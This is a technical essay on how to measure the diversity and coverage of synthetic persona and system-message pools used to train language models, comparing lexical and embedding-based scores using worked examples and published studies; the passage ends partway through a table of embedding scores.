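# Measuring the diversity and coverage of synthetic personas and system messages

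## What is measured, and at which stage

Diversity is how much the texts in a collection differ from one another, and coverage is how much of some wider range they reach. Developers of large language models produce synthetic collections, mostly by prompting other language models, and use them to train or test a model that should serve many kinds of people. Each text may describe an imaginary user, state what a user cares about, or give an instruction on how to answer. Some of these collections have a few hundred texts and one has a billion. Developers judge the large ones by scores because there are too many texts to read, and the meaning of a score depends a good deal on what it was computed from.

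### What the pools contain

A system message is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The most familiar one is "You are a helpful assistant." *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) lists the default messages of eight models. One forbids the model to refuse anything and another tells it to be cautious, but most call for roughly the same polite, thorough helper. In early experiments, Lee and colleagues noticed that open-source models, unlike proprietary ones, did not adapt when a system message spelled out a particular user's preferences. They suspected that models trained with only one generic message get no practice in changing their answers when the message changes. To test this, they trained a model called Janus on nearly 200,000 varied messages. A model that can adapt to system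 messages does not need retraining for each new user.

A persona is a short description of a person, which developers use to make a model write for or as that person. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built Persona Hub, a pool of a billion personas, to vary the prompts they gave a model. Leaving random sampling aside, a model returns one output per prompt, so a billion different math problems need roughly a billion different prompts. Adding a different persona to the same request produces a different prompt. When a request for a math problem includes "a moving company driver", the problem concerns fuel and distances; when it includes "a chemical kinetics researcher", the problem concerns reaction rates. Ge and colleagues collected personas by showing a model web pages and asking who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike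 each one. This method misses people who leave few traces on the web, such as children and beggars, so they also asked the model who would have a close relationship with a persona they already had, and repeated this step six times.

A value profile describes in plain language what a user cares about and what kind of answers they want. The profiles in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) summarize a person's own example judgments and preserve more than 70% of the useful information in them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), Poole and Jahanbakhsh started with numerical scores instead. A representative sample of 959 people in the United States filled in a 57-item questionnaire, which scored each of them on 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. A set of axes like these 19 is called a value space, and each respondent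 is a point in it. For one test condition, Poole and Jahanbakhsh converted the scores into words by giving every value a label, from "Strongly prioritizes" down to "Much lower priority".

These kinds of text overlap, since a system message often contains a persona or a value profile. Lee and colleagues built their system messages from values, which are detailed descriptions of a quality that a good answer should have. They wrote 107 values by hand, grouped under style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo then generated three sets of new values for each of 65,653 user requests and turned each set into a system message. For example, one user asked for a Python function that finds the longer of two strings. One system message for this request describes a Python mentor whose audience knows the basics and wants to see several approaches, and GPT-4 Turbo's answer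 under that message gives two versions of the function.

Pools of this size contain many near-copies. Ge and colleagues removed them in two passes, one that compared the words of the descriptions and one that compared their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. The numbers serve as coordinates that define an arrow. The usual score, cosine similarity, depends on the angle between two arrows and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ge and colleagues discarded personas that scored above 0.9 against another. A comparison of words would treat "a retired beekeeper" and "a former apiarist" as mostly different, while a good embedding should place them close together. But what counts as similar depends on the embedding model's training, and no coordinate is labelled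 with a trait such as "bluntness". Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) warn in *Persona Generators* that on open-ended text these scores do not reliably separate differences of meaning from differences of style or from incoherence.

### From the pool to the trained model

A score can measure any of four stages: the text of the pool, the values that the text expresses, the answers of the teacher model (the model that writes the example answers for training), and the behavior of the model trained on those answers. Variety can disappear at each step from one stage to the next. Two invented pools of four system messages each illustrate the first step.

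Pool A:

- "You are a retired beekeeper from Oslo; give warm, thorough answers."
- "You are a Nairobi tax lawyer; reply kindly and in full detail."
- "You are a jazz drummer raising twins; be gentle and explain everything."
- "You are a marine cartographer; answer patiently and at length."

Pool B:

- "Answer briefly and be gentle."
- "Answer briefly and be blunt."
- "Answer at length and be gentle."
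- "Answer at length and be blunt."

Pool A varies the speaker but calls for only one behavior, while Pool B uses nearly identical sentences to call for four. Almost any comparison of wording will rate Pool A as more varied, and most embeddings probably will too, because beekeeping and tax law are further apart than "gentle" and "blunt" in otherwise identical sentences. But Pool A is nearly useless for teaching a model to follow instructions about length and tone, because a model that ignored the system message and always answered gently and at length would satisfy all four requests. Pool A is the better choice for generating varied math problems, since Pool B is likely to yield much the same problem four times in different tones.

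The next loss can occur when the teacher answers, though evidence on this step is mixed. Ge and colleagues took pairs of personas at set levels of similarity and had a model write a math problem for each persona. More similar personas tended to give more similar problems, but the problems tended to be less alike than the personas. Personas with a similarity of 0.9 mostly gave problems with a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. Their conclusion that Persona Hub can keep synthetic data diverse even at a billion items goes a little beyond this result. Similarity scores for math problems are not directly comparable with those for one-line descriptions, and many of the problems mention the persona's profession, which by itself pushes their embeddings apart. When the prompt also required the problem to be about finance and probability, the problems became more alike. A teacher answering a user's request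 is similarly constrained, because the request has already fixed the topic.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persona sets with more distance between their members produce answers with more distance between them. Across 14 ways of choosing a persona set, the two distances tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.40 on a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects and 0.55 on open-ended chat requests. With 14 data points, the 90% interval for the lower correlation runs from −0.19 to 0.78, so the data for that task are compatible with no relation.

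In other settings the differences between personas nearly vanish. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them fill in a personality questionnaire, rate moral scenarios and introduce themselves. Across the moral scenarios, the persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. Real people who share a political label also disagree a great deal, and the study had no human answers to those scenarios, so the right figure is unknown, but it is hard to believe it is that close to zero. Most of the eight models are open-weight systems with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

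Teacher models also tend to reduce diversity for reasons unrelated to personas. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) finds that model-written answers are about three times as long as human ones and less varied in wording (79.6 against 89.2 on its lexical score). The gap in variety of meaning was much smaller (0.951 against 0.971).

The model trained on the teacher's answers needs to be measured separately. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version given extra training on literary characters. As a rough measure of range, they calculated the share of human respondents whose questionnaire answers resembled those of at least one simulated persona. The share fell from 47% to 16% after the extra training, and from 64% to 56% in a second pair of models. Training on characters from novels differs from training on a pool of user preferences, so these results show that persona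 training can narrow a model's range, but not how often it does. The narrowing also depended on the task. The Llama version that scored 16% on the personality questionnaire used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral scenarios.

A score from one stage therefore doesn't determine the score at the next, so it is sensible to measure at more than one. Paglieri and colleagues had other models judge whether the text of their personas was plausible, computed diversity from questionnaire answers, and then put the personas into open-ended situations. One was a car crash caused by a distracted driver. Personas from the comparison methods stayed polite and cooperative even though their cars were badly damaged, while those from a generator the team had optimized for variety reacted in a range of ways, including with anger.

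### Four properties that go by the name of diversity

Even at a single stage, people use "diverse" for several properties that can come apart.

The most literal measure of diversity is how far apart pairs of members in the pool are. Moon and colleagues selected small sets of personas from a fixed pool so that the two closest members would be as far apart as possible. On their scale of embedding distance, the closest pair was 20.98 apart, compared with 13.67 for a random set.

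Balance is how evenly a pool is divided among its kinds of persona. A pool with a hundred kinds is not very varied if one kind makes up 95% of it. Answers can be unbalanced too. In Xiao and colleagues' study, the Llama version used only three points of a five-point personality scale, and 83.7% of its answers were the middle one. Its effective number of options, which weights each option by how often it was used, was 1.36, so its answers were about as varied as an even split among 1.36 options. The figure for humans was 3.69.

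Coverage is the share of a stated space, or of a reference set, that has a pool member in or near it. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) fully covers a designed grid by pairing each of 18 value profiles from the World Values Survey with each of 16 combinations of style preferences, which gives 288 user profiles. Pool B similarly covers all four combinations of length and tone, while Pool A covers only one.

A set of personas can be far apart from one another and still cover little of the pool they came from. Moon and colleagues measured coverage by fixing a radius and counting how many personas in the original pool lay within that radius of at least one selected member. A random set covered 58.9% of the pool, while a set whose members were far apart covered only 0.5%, because they lay at the edges, where there were almost no other personas.

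Match to a real population is how closely the proportions in the pool follow those of the people it represents. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nemotron-Personas, which is meant to match real populations in this way. NVIDIA bases each regional set on census and administrative statistics. The personas cover about 29,000 ZIP code areas and more than 560 occupations. A training recipe uses the American set for general chat and safety data.

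Match and coverage conflict because real populations are lopsided. If nine users in ten want long and gentle answers, Pool A matches the population better than Pool B, even though it covers only a quarter of the space. Many of the 959 real profiles that Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected crowded into similar regions of the value space, so for testing they kept 152, eight for each value, chosen to be as far apart as possible. The smaller set no longer represents the country, but it doesn't need to for testing whether a model can follow unusual priorities. Paglieri and colleagues argue for coverage on similar grounds. Rare users cause many of the failures that matter, and a pool that covers everything can be cut down later to match any population, whereas reweighting a narrower pool cannot add the users it lacks.

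### Scores with and without a reference set

A developer can measure difference and balance from the pool alone, given some way to compare texts or sort them into kinds. Measuring match always requires a reference set of outside data, such as human survey answers. Coverage can be measured with or without a reference set. A developer may state the axes in advance, as with length and tone, or may measure how much of the range found in a set of human answers the pool covers.

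Scores without a reference set are easy to compute, but they do not distinguish realistic variety from noise. In Xiao and colleagues' study of eight models, MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model, looked best on two such scores. Its personality answers varied along more dimensions than human answers do (an estimated 22.3 against 14.4) and did not clump together. But its answers came near those of only 6% of the human respondents, and it barely followed the personality levels in its personas.

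A reference set has its own limits. The human answers in that study came from 2,058 participants in the United States, while the personas came from many countries. Xiao and colleagues expect that the models would look worse against a worldwide sample, which is plausible, but they had no such sample to check. A mismatch is also easily blamed on the wrong stage. Paglieri and colleagues compared questionnaire answers from 100 Nemotron personas with those of 1,000 real people. The Nemotron personas covered 51.5% of the human distribution, while personas from the team's own generator, which had no access to the human data, covered 62.9%. But one model, Gemma 3 27B, role-played every persona, so the shortfall may come from the Nemotron descriptions or from how Gemma role-played them, and a score computed from the answers cannot separate the two.

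## Lexical measures: varied wording and repeated text

Lexical measures compare the words in a pool but not their meanings. They need no embedding model or reference set. Developers who describe a synthetic dataset as diverse often cite a lexical measure as evidence.

### The formulas

The crudest measure is the number of unique strings, which is the number of texts left after removing exact copies. Changing a single word makes a new string, so a high count shows little more than that the texts are not exact copies of each other.

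The type-token ratio works on words:

> type-token ratio = distinct words ÷ total words

Pool A, the four invented personas who all give gentle, thorough answers, has 34 distinct words out of 45, a ratio of 0.76. Pool B, which has four combinations of length and tone, has 8 out of 22, or 0.36. Pool A's ratio is about twice as high, even though it specifies only one behavior and Pool B specifies four. Many of Pool A's distinct words are jobs, places and family details. Pool B varies behavior by recombining a few words, and each repeated word lowers the ratio.

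Distinct-n applies the same division to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

> distinct-n = distinct n-grams ÷ total n-grams

Some researchers add up distinct-1 to distinct-4 and call the sum the n-gram diversity score, which can be at most 4.

Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score over all pairs of texts in a pool, and a low value means little overlap. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the n-grams in one text also occur in another, usually for n from 1 to 4. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and lowers the result when the first text is shorter than the second.

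ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, then

> ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (m + n)

"Answer briefly and be gentle" and "Answer at length and be gentle" share the sequence "answer and be gentle", so their score is 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73.

Self-repetition is about longer phrases that recur across texts. For each 4-gram i in a text, let Nᵢ be the number of other texts that contain it. Then

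> self-repetition of a text = log(N₁ + N₂ + … + 1)

and the pool's score is the average over its texts.

The compression ratio comes from running the whole pool through a file compressor such as gzip, which replaces repeated strings with short pointers to their earlier occurrence. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) gives the formula as

> compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size

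so a higher ratio means more repetition. *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting source articles as training data, treats a lower ratio as the sign of repetition, so it is worth checking which way up a paper writes the fraction. A variant first replaces every word with its part-of-speech tag (noun, verb and so on). Compressing the tags picks up sentence patterns that persist when all the words change.

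| Measure | Pool A | Pool B | More varied if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.76 | 0.36 | higher |
| Distinct-2 | 0.85 | 0.44 | higher |
| Mean ROUGE-L over pairs | 0.31 | 0.70 | lower |
| Self-repetition | 0 | 0.90 | lower |

Pool A scores better on every measure in the table. Its self-repetition score is perfect, although all four of its messages open with "You are a", because the measure counts repeated 4-grams and that opening has only three words. The table omits compression because gzip's fixed overhead dominates the result for texts this short.

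Pairwise measures are also slow. A pool of 50,000 texts has 1.25 billion pairs, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that its pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours on a collection of about that size. Compression ratios need only a single pass over the texts and correlate strongly with most of the other n-gram scores. The paper therefore recommends reporting compression ratios along with self-repetition and self-BLEU, which correlate less strongly with them.

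### Length and pool size

The type-token ratio falls as a text grows, because every extra word adds to the total but only a new word adds to the distinct count. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace this observation to psychologists in the 1940s, who found that a child's ratio fell as the child said more. Adding texts to a pool also lowers the ratio. The first message of Pool B has a ratio of 1.00 on its own, the first two together have 0.60, and all four have 0.36.

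This bias can reverse a ranking. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared news articles by journalists with summaries of them by six language models. The articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62. GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36, so they appeared more varied than the articles. When every text was cut to the same length, the articles were slightly more varied (2.27 against 2.29). Llama-2's summaries, which had also appeared more varied than the articles, became the most repetitive, at 2.96. Correcting for length also changed the ranking of five collections of training instructions. Dolly, which was written by people, had the least repetition before the correction and the third least after it.

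For the toy pools, the bias is in the opposite direction. Pool A is twice as long as Pool B but still has the higher ratio, which would rise to 0.86 if only Pool A's first 22 words were counted.

Sampling equal numbers of texts does not remove the effect of length, because the texts themselves can be longer in one sample than in the other. *PersonaHate* (2026), which uses personas to generate hate speech for research, drew 5,000 texts from its own dataset and 5,000 from an older one. The new sample had nearly twice the vocabulary (25,129 distinct words against 13,593) and a higher distinct-1 (0.085 against 0.074). Dividing vocabulary by distinct-1 gives the total number of words, about 296,000 and 184,000, so the new texts are about 60% longer on average. Extra length raises the vocabulary count and lowers distinct-1. The new sample's advantage on distinct-1 is therefore probably real and,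 if anything, understated, but a good deal of the difference in vocabulary is due to length.

There are several remedies. *SPA* discards texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. *MirrorBench* (2026), a test of how human-like simulated users sound, uses two scores that vary less with length. The moving-average type-token ratio slides a window along the text, computes the ratio inside each window and averages the results. The other score, HD-D, works from the number of distinct words one would expect in a random draw of s words from the text. A word that occurs f times among N has this chance of turning up in the draw:

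> 1 − C(N − f, s) ÷ C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from N. Summing the chances over all the words gives the expected number of distinct ones.

The moving average has a serious drawback for pools: with a window of 50 words, it measures repetition within messages and hardly any between them. Ten thousand copies of one well-written message would score about as well as the single message. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports a moving average near 0.88 for the user requests in its benchmark and compares that with natural text. The comparison is fair as a comment on the requests' style, but the figure doesn't measure how much the requests differ from one another. The same is true of any ratio that a developer computes for each text separately and then averages.

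Liu and colleagues corrected distinct-1 itself. They divided the number of distinct words, N, by the number one would expect if all C words in the sample came at random from a vocabulary of V equally likely words:

> adjusted distinct = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1) ÷ V)^C])

Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the variety of replies from ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.42 for the plain score and 0.62 for the adjusted one. On film subtitles, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. The adjustment suits collections of moderate size. With the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues used, the expected number of distinct words in a 45-word text is almost exactly 45, so the adjustment changes almost nothing. In a million words, the expected number is practically the whole vocabulary. The score then becomes the share of the vocabulary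 that the pool uses, which can only grow as a developer adds texts, so the adjusted score favors large pools, while the plain score is biased against them.

### Paraphrases and templates

Correcting for length doesn't solve the larger problem that different words can carry the same meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested for this problem by asking crowdworkers to write sets of replies to a prompt. Some sets had varied content and others repeated one message, but the crowdworkers were told to vary the wording in both. In one example, where somebody asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes, one set of answers ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", and the other has five ways to say "not much". Human raters easily separated the two kinds of set, while distinct-n gave them heavily overlapping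 scores.

Lexical measures can score paraphrases as more diverse than sentences that differ in meaning. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, show two sets of four sentences about a couple walking a dog in a park. One set varies in content and includes a couple who leave the dog at home and a dog who enjoys the walk. The other mostly rearranges a single sentence, for example by moving "every morning" from the end to the beginning. The rearranged set scores 0.593 and the varied set 0.486 on 1 minus self-BLEU (n-grams up to 3), where higher means more varied. Moving phrases around breaks up n-grams without changing the meaning. Zhang and colleagues also scored sentences with their words in random order, and the lexical measures rated these as highly diverse. When all the sentences were well formed, the measures agreed reasonably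 well with diversity ratings from GPT-4o, so they are safer on a pool that someone has already checked for quality.

Templates produce the opposite error, in which a repetitive pool looks varied because averaging hides the repetition. *Loyal Agents* reports self-BLEU below 0.02 and distinct-2 above 0.22, and concludes that it has effectively eliminated repeated templates. One of its two sets has 6,700 requests and a self-BLEU of 0.011. A set of that size built from 100 templates, with 67 near-copies of each, could score about the same. Only about 1% of pairs would share a template, so the average would be 0.01 even if those pairs scored 1 and all others 0. The distinct-2 figure of 0.223 is better evidence, since 67 exact copies of each request would lower it to about 0.015. However, filling the templates with different names and amounts would raise it again.

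### Do detailed personas vary the wording?

*Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) reports the largest lexical test of persona prompts. Its two parts cover prompts that a model wrote for personas and answers that a model gave in the role of a persona. Neither involves training a model on the texts.

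Kambhatla and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that language models had written for personas from Persona Hub, a pool of a billion personas, with two sets that people wrote, Dolly and No Robots. The persona-based sets were more repetitive, with compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47 for the human sets. Their n-gram diversity scores were lower, at 2.00 and 1.51 against 2.33 and 2.44, and self-repetition and the part-of-speech ratio also showed less variety. A pool of a billion different personas evidently does not guarantee prompts as varied in wording as those of ordinary human writers. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Kambhatla and colleagues do not report text lengths for the four sets or adjust for them.

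The second part paired each of 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly with each of 100 personas from Persona Hub. Each persona had a detailed version, such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and a short version that kept only the first clause, "a PR manager". This makes 10,000 answers for each version (the paper's figure of 100,000 looks like a mistake). In half of the conditions, the prompt also set a word limit, which was the length of the human answer in Dolly rounded up to the nearest ten. The results for the two largest models are below; lower numbers mean more varied wording.

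| Condition | DeepSeek-V3, compression ratio | DeepSeek-V3, self-repetition | Llama-3.3-70B, compression ratio | Llama-3.3-70B, self-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.36 | 0.86 | 2.77 | 1.89 |
| Shortened persona | 2.30 | 0.54 | 2.71 | 2.39 |
| Detailed persona | 2.27 | 0.59 | 2.71 | 2.50 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.29 | 0.11 | 2.57 | 0.52 |
| Shortened persona, word limit | 2.24 | 0.09 | 2.51 | 0.61 |
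| Detailed persona, word limit | 2.20 | 0.09 | 2.51 | 0.68 |

The human answers scored 2.51 and 0.55. Adding a persona lowered the compression ratio slightly in both models, but it made Llama repeat long phrases more often. Adding detail to the persona improved the compression ratio by only 0.03 or 0.04 with DeepSeek and made no difference with Llama.

The word limit had a larger effect than the personas on most of these scores. Some of that effect must come from the length bias, because shorter texts score better even when the writing is no more varied. The fairest comparisons are between rows with the same limit, where the persona still improves the compression score slightly (from 2.29 to 2.20 for DeepSeek and from 2.57 to 2.51 for Llama).

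Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas help larger models in particular, but their numbers don't clearly show this. Without a word limit, detailed personas lowered the compression ratio by 0.12 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.14 in the 8-billion model and 0.06 in the 70-billion model. They increased self-repetition in all three. Only DeepSeek-V3, the fourth model, improved on every word-based score, and it differs from the Llama models in much more than size.

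The design probably understates the effect of personas. To compute a score, Kambhatla and colleagues took one answer to each of the 100 prompts, gave each prompt a different persona, and repeated this with 100 random pairings. Answers to different prompts use different words whatever the persona, so most of the measured variety comes from the prompts. A developer who wants many different answers to one request would learn more from scoring a hundred answers to the same prompt.

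In one check, Kambhatla and colleagues held the prompt fixed and used embeddings to compare DeepSeek's answers under a detailed persona with its answers under a shortened one. The average cosine similarity was 0.79 (standard deviation 0.12), which they read as a high overlap in content. Their examples support this reading. Asked for day trips near San Francisco, DeepSeek recommended Napa Valley and Muir Woods with no persona, as a PR manager, and as a PR manager for influencers, and in the last case it added a remark about travel vlogs. But without a baseline for how similar answers to the same prompt are under unrelated personas, one can't tell how much of the 0.79 comes from the shared job title and how much from the shared prompt. Longer prompts went with more similar answers (a rank correlation of 0.36), so the prompt probably accounts for a good part of the similarity.

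Other studies also find that personas have little effect on wording unless the prompt asks for different wording. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) ran 100 simulated interviews about sweets in each of three conditions. The type-token ratio was 0.443 for the baseline and 0.435 and 0.433 for two sets of newly generated personas. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) had several models write shopping queries under different kinds of prompt. Prompts with an instruction about syntax produced the most varied wording. Prompts that added other information without a syntax instruction scored within 0.003 of the baseline on distinct-2. With the syntax instruction, Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 varied their phrasing much more, but Qwen3 became more repetitive.

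### The diversity claim for the Multifaceted Collection

A pool of system messages raises the same difficulties on a larger scale. Lee and colleagues built the Multifaceted Collection in 2024 to train their model Janus. Like the developers of many later datasets, they needed a way to show that their generated messages, about 200,000 in all, were varied. They reported counts and an overlap score as evidence.

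The collection contains 65,653 user instructions, 196,956 system messages and 797,904 values, all unique. Each system message combines about four values, one for each of the collection's four dimensions (style, harmlessness and so on). Four values per message would make 787,824, so practically every value GPT-4 Turbo wrote was a new string. This is to be expected when a model tailors each description to a particular request, and it doesn't show how many different preferences there are. The published examples for background knowledge include "Basic understanding of rust programming and memory management" and "Familiarity with basic sql". These strings differ, but both describe a reader who is a programmer with some grounding. The level of knowledge isn't always consistent either, since "Intermediate php knowledge" appears under the heading for experts.

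To score overlap, Lee and colleagues compared the three sets of values written for the same instruction. Comparing each pair of sets on each of the four dimensions gives 12 ROUGE-L scores per instruction. The average was about 0.21. The paper also reports a maximum of 0.25, presumably the highest of several averages, because some of the nearly 800,000 individual scores would surely be higher. Lee and colleagues describe the result as significant diversity and say the preferences are well distributed within the collection.

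The score supports only the narrower claim that the three system messages for one instruction word their values differently. That matters for training, because the model is trained on three different answers to the same request. But the score doesn't compare messages across instructions. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo had written three sets of values once (a patient tutor, a terse expert and a playful storyteller, say) and attached lightly reworded versions of them to all 65,653 instructions. The average would still be about 0.21, and with enough rewording the count of unique strings would be just as high, even though the pool would contain only three kinds of message.

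Nothing suggests that the collection is nearly that uniform. GPT-4 Turbo worked from random combinations of the handwritten values, and their 18 subdimensions grew to 6,027. But the evidence doesn't show where the real number of kinds lies between three and 196,956. The messages form about 19 billion pairs, too many to score, but scoring a random sample of a few thousand pairs from different instructions would have taken little compute. The result would still have to be interpreted carefully, because two messages about different topics share few words even when they ask for the same tone.

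Lee and colleagues made one comparison between separate sets of messages, to show that their test messages were new. The average ROUGE-L between test and training messages was 0.17. An average is the wrong statistic for this purpose, because a test message with one near-copy in the training set and thousands of unrelated messages would still have a low average. The statistic to report is each test message's highest ROUGE-L with any training message.

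They also tried letting GPT-4 Turbo invent preferences without the four dimensions. In ten samples, these preferences were more specific to the topic, but some were irrelevant, such as an interest in nutrition for a math problem that involved apples. A lexical score would probably have favored this version, since irrelevant topics add new words.

### Finding duplicates and templates

Lexical measures are much more dependable for finding repetition. If two personas share nearly all their phrases, one is almost certainly redundant, and detecting the overlap doesn't require analyzing meaning. The most useful output is then a list of the repetitive texts, which a developer can read and delete.

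*HACHIMI* (2026), a pipeline that generates student personas, looks for repeated text largely by comparing character sequences. It reduces each persona to a 64-bit fingerprint computed from its three-character sequences, so that similar texts get fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. Fingerprints are quick to compare, and *HACHIMI* lists pairs that differ in very few bits as near-duplicates. It also compares the paragraphs on values, creativity and mental health within each persona. If two of them share most of their character sequences, the persona is probably filler.

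A simple count of unique openings can miss templates, because changing the name in a stock sentence is enough to make it unique. To detect templates, Xiao and colleagues took the first sentence of up to 500 self-introductions per model, replaced names and numbers with placeholders, and calculated the share of introductions with the most common resulting skeleton. This share was 13.6% for Qwen3-4B and 20.5% for CoSER-Llama-8B, the Llama model with extra training on literary characters, even though CoSER-Llama-8B had a higher percentage of unique openings in the simple count (73.5% against 57.4%). A developer can apply the same method to system messages by masking the job title and the topic.

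A lexical score can also steer generation. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, generate several candidates for each new training example. They calculate how much each candidate would raise the diversity of the examples so far:

> gain = diversity(existing examples + candidate) − diversity(existing examples)

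Greenstein and colleagues rank the candidates under lexical, syntactic and semantic measures and merge the rankings. A separate filter removes requests that are unrealistic or do not match the intended function, because the procedure would otherwise favor strange wording. Since the candidates were selected for high scores on these measures, such scores are no longer evidence of diversity, so Greenstein and colleagues evaluated the finished dataset on measures they had not optimized.

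### Using a language model to detect repetition

Gzip only recognizes a repeat if the characters match. A language model can recognize looser repetition, and Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, turn this into a diversity score. They show a base model (one without chat training) several answers to the same prompt, one after another, and record how surprising it finds each one, given the answers before it. If the answers are much alike, the later ones become easy to predict. The surprise of the k-th answer r is

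> aₖ = −log₂ P(rₖ | prompt, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) ÷ length of rₖ in bytes

which is also the number of bits per byte that an ideal compressor built on that model would need. Khoriaty and colleagues average over many random orders and keep the value for the last answer, aₙ. Random characters would get a very high value, so they multiply by a coherence term C, which is lower the more surprising the answers are when the model sees each one alone:

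> C = 2^(−average surprise per byte of each answer on its own)
>
> score = C × aₙ

To validate the score, they used data from Tevet and Berant, which consists of sets of five human-written replies, each set labeled as high or low in content variety. For each of nine tasks, they measured the share of sets classified correctly by the best possible cutoff on the score. The new score beat distinct-n on six tasks. On its best task, it classified 84.6% of sets correctly, compared with 74.6% for distinct-n. Three of the six wins come from a subset where distinct-n has almost no correlation with the label, so beating it there is easy. On the six tasks outside that subset, each score won three. A plain embedding measure beat the new score on all nine tasks, and using a larger base model did not close the gap.

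The coherence term doesn't always work either. In a trial with artificial texts and Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, scrambled answers built on a few templates scored 0.29, higher than the 0.19 for coherent answers of a few different kinds. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on the whole benchmark, so those results probably make it look somewhat better than it is. In their later test on successive training stages of one model, the formula showed the expected decline in diversity, but so did Liu and colleagues' adjusted distinct score.

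The method therefore recognizes paraphrase modestly better, and it was tested on sets of five or ten answers to one prompt. Nobody has shown that it works on a pool of personas or system messages, and a pool of 200,000 would not fit into a model's context, so a developer would have to score samples. It would also very likely rank the toy pools the same way as the type-token ratio does. Pool B's messages form a grid, so a capable model that has read three of them can predict the fourth almost word for word, but it would not predict Pool A's marine cartographer.

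## Embedding measures: distance and spread between texts

Embedding measures compare texts by their positions in an embedding model's space, so paraphrases should distort them less than they distort lexical measures. How well they work depends on the formula and on which differences between texts the embedding model captures.

### From texts to a score

An embedding model first turns each of the n texts into a vector of d numbers. A program then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors and stores the results in an n × n similarity matrix S. Finally, a formula reduces the matrix, or sometimes the embeddings themselves, to a single number.

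Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 of these formulas in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and found that their names are unreliable. The sum of all pairwise distances has three names in the literature, and one of them, "Remote-Clique", is also used for the mean. A paper's formula is a safer guide than its name for the measure.

The most common measure is the mean pairwise distance, where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of texts i and j:

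> mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − sᵢⱼ) over all pairs

It rewards a pool in which a typical pair is far apart. The nearest-neighbor distance, which Su and colleagues call the Chamfer distance, looks only at each text's closest companion, so it rewards a pool without near-copies:

> nearest-neighbor distance = average over all texts of (1 − similarity to the closest other text)

The radius uses the coordinates directly. If σⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j across the pool, then

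> radius = (σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σ_d)^(1/d)

The radius is higher when variation is spread across all coordinates than when it is concentrated in a few. With two coordinates, standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.10 give a radius of 0.10, while 0.19 and 0.01 give 0.04. If any coordinate has no variation, the radius is zero.

The log-determinant measures volume:

> log-determinant = log det(S)

If each embedding is an arrow of length 1, the arrows form the edges of a slanted box, and the determinant of S is the square of the box's volume. The measure is higher when each text adds a direction the others lack. An exact copy of a text flattens the box, so the determinant becomes zero and its logarithm becomes minus infinity. This also happens when a pool has more texts than the embedding has coordinates. Su and colleagues avoid this by adding a millionth to each diagonal entry of S.

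The Vendi score starts from the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the scaled matrix S/n:

> Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λₙ log λₙ))

Each eigenvalue is the share of the pool that lies along one of n perpendicular directions. The shares sum to 1, and their entropy (the expression inside the exponential) is highest when they are equal. Taking the exponential converts the entropy into an effective number of distinct texts. The score is 1 when all texts have the same embedding and n when all the embeddings are perpendicular to each other.

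Suppose a pool has four texts and every pair has the same similarity s. One eigenvalue is then (1 + 3s) ÷ 4 and the other three are each (1 − s) ÷ 4. At s = 0.5, the first is 0.625 and the others are each 0.125. Their entropy is 0.294 + 0.780 = 1.074, so the Vendi score is e^1.074, or about 2.93. At s = 0.9, the first is 0.925 and the others are each 0.025, so the score is about 1.42.

The table adds two pools that contain copies.

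| Pool of four texts | Mean pairwise distance | Nearest-neighbor distance | Log-determinant | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair at similarity 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.16 | 2.93 |
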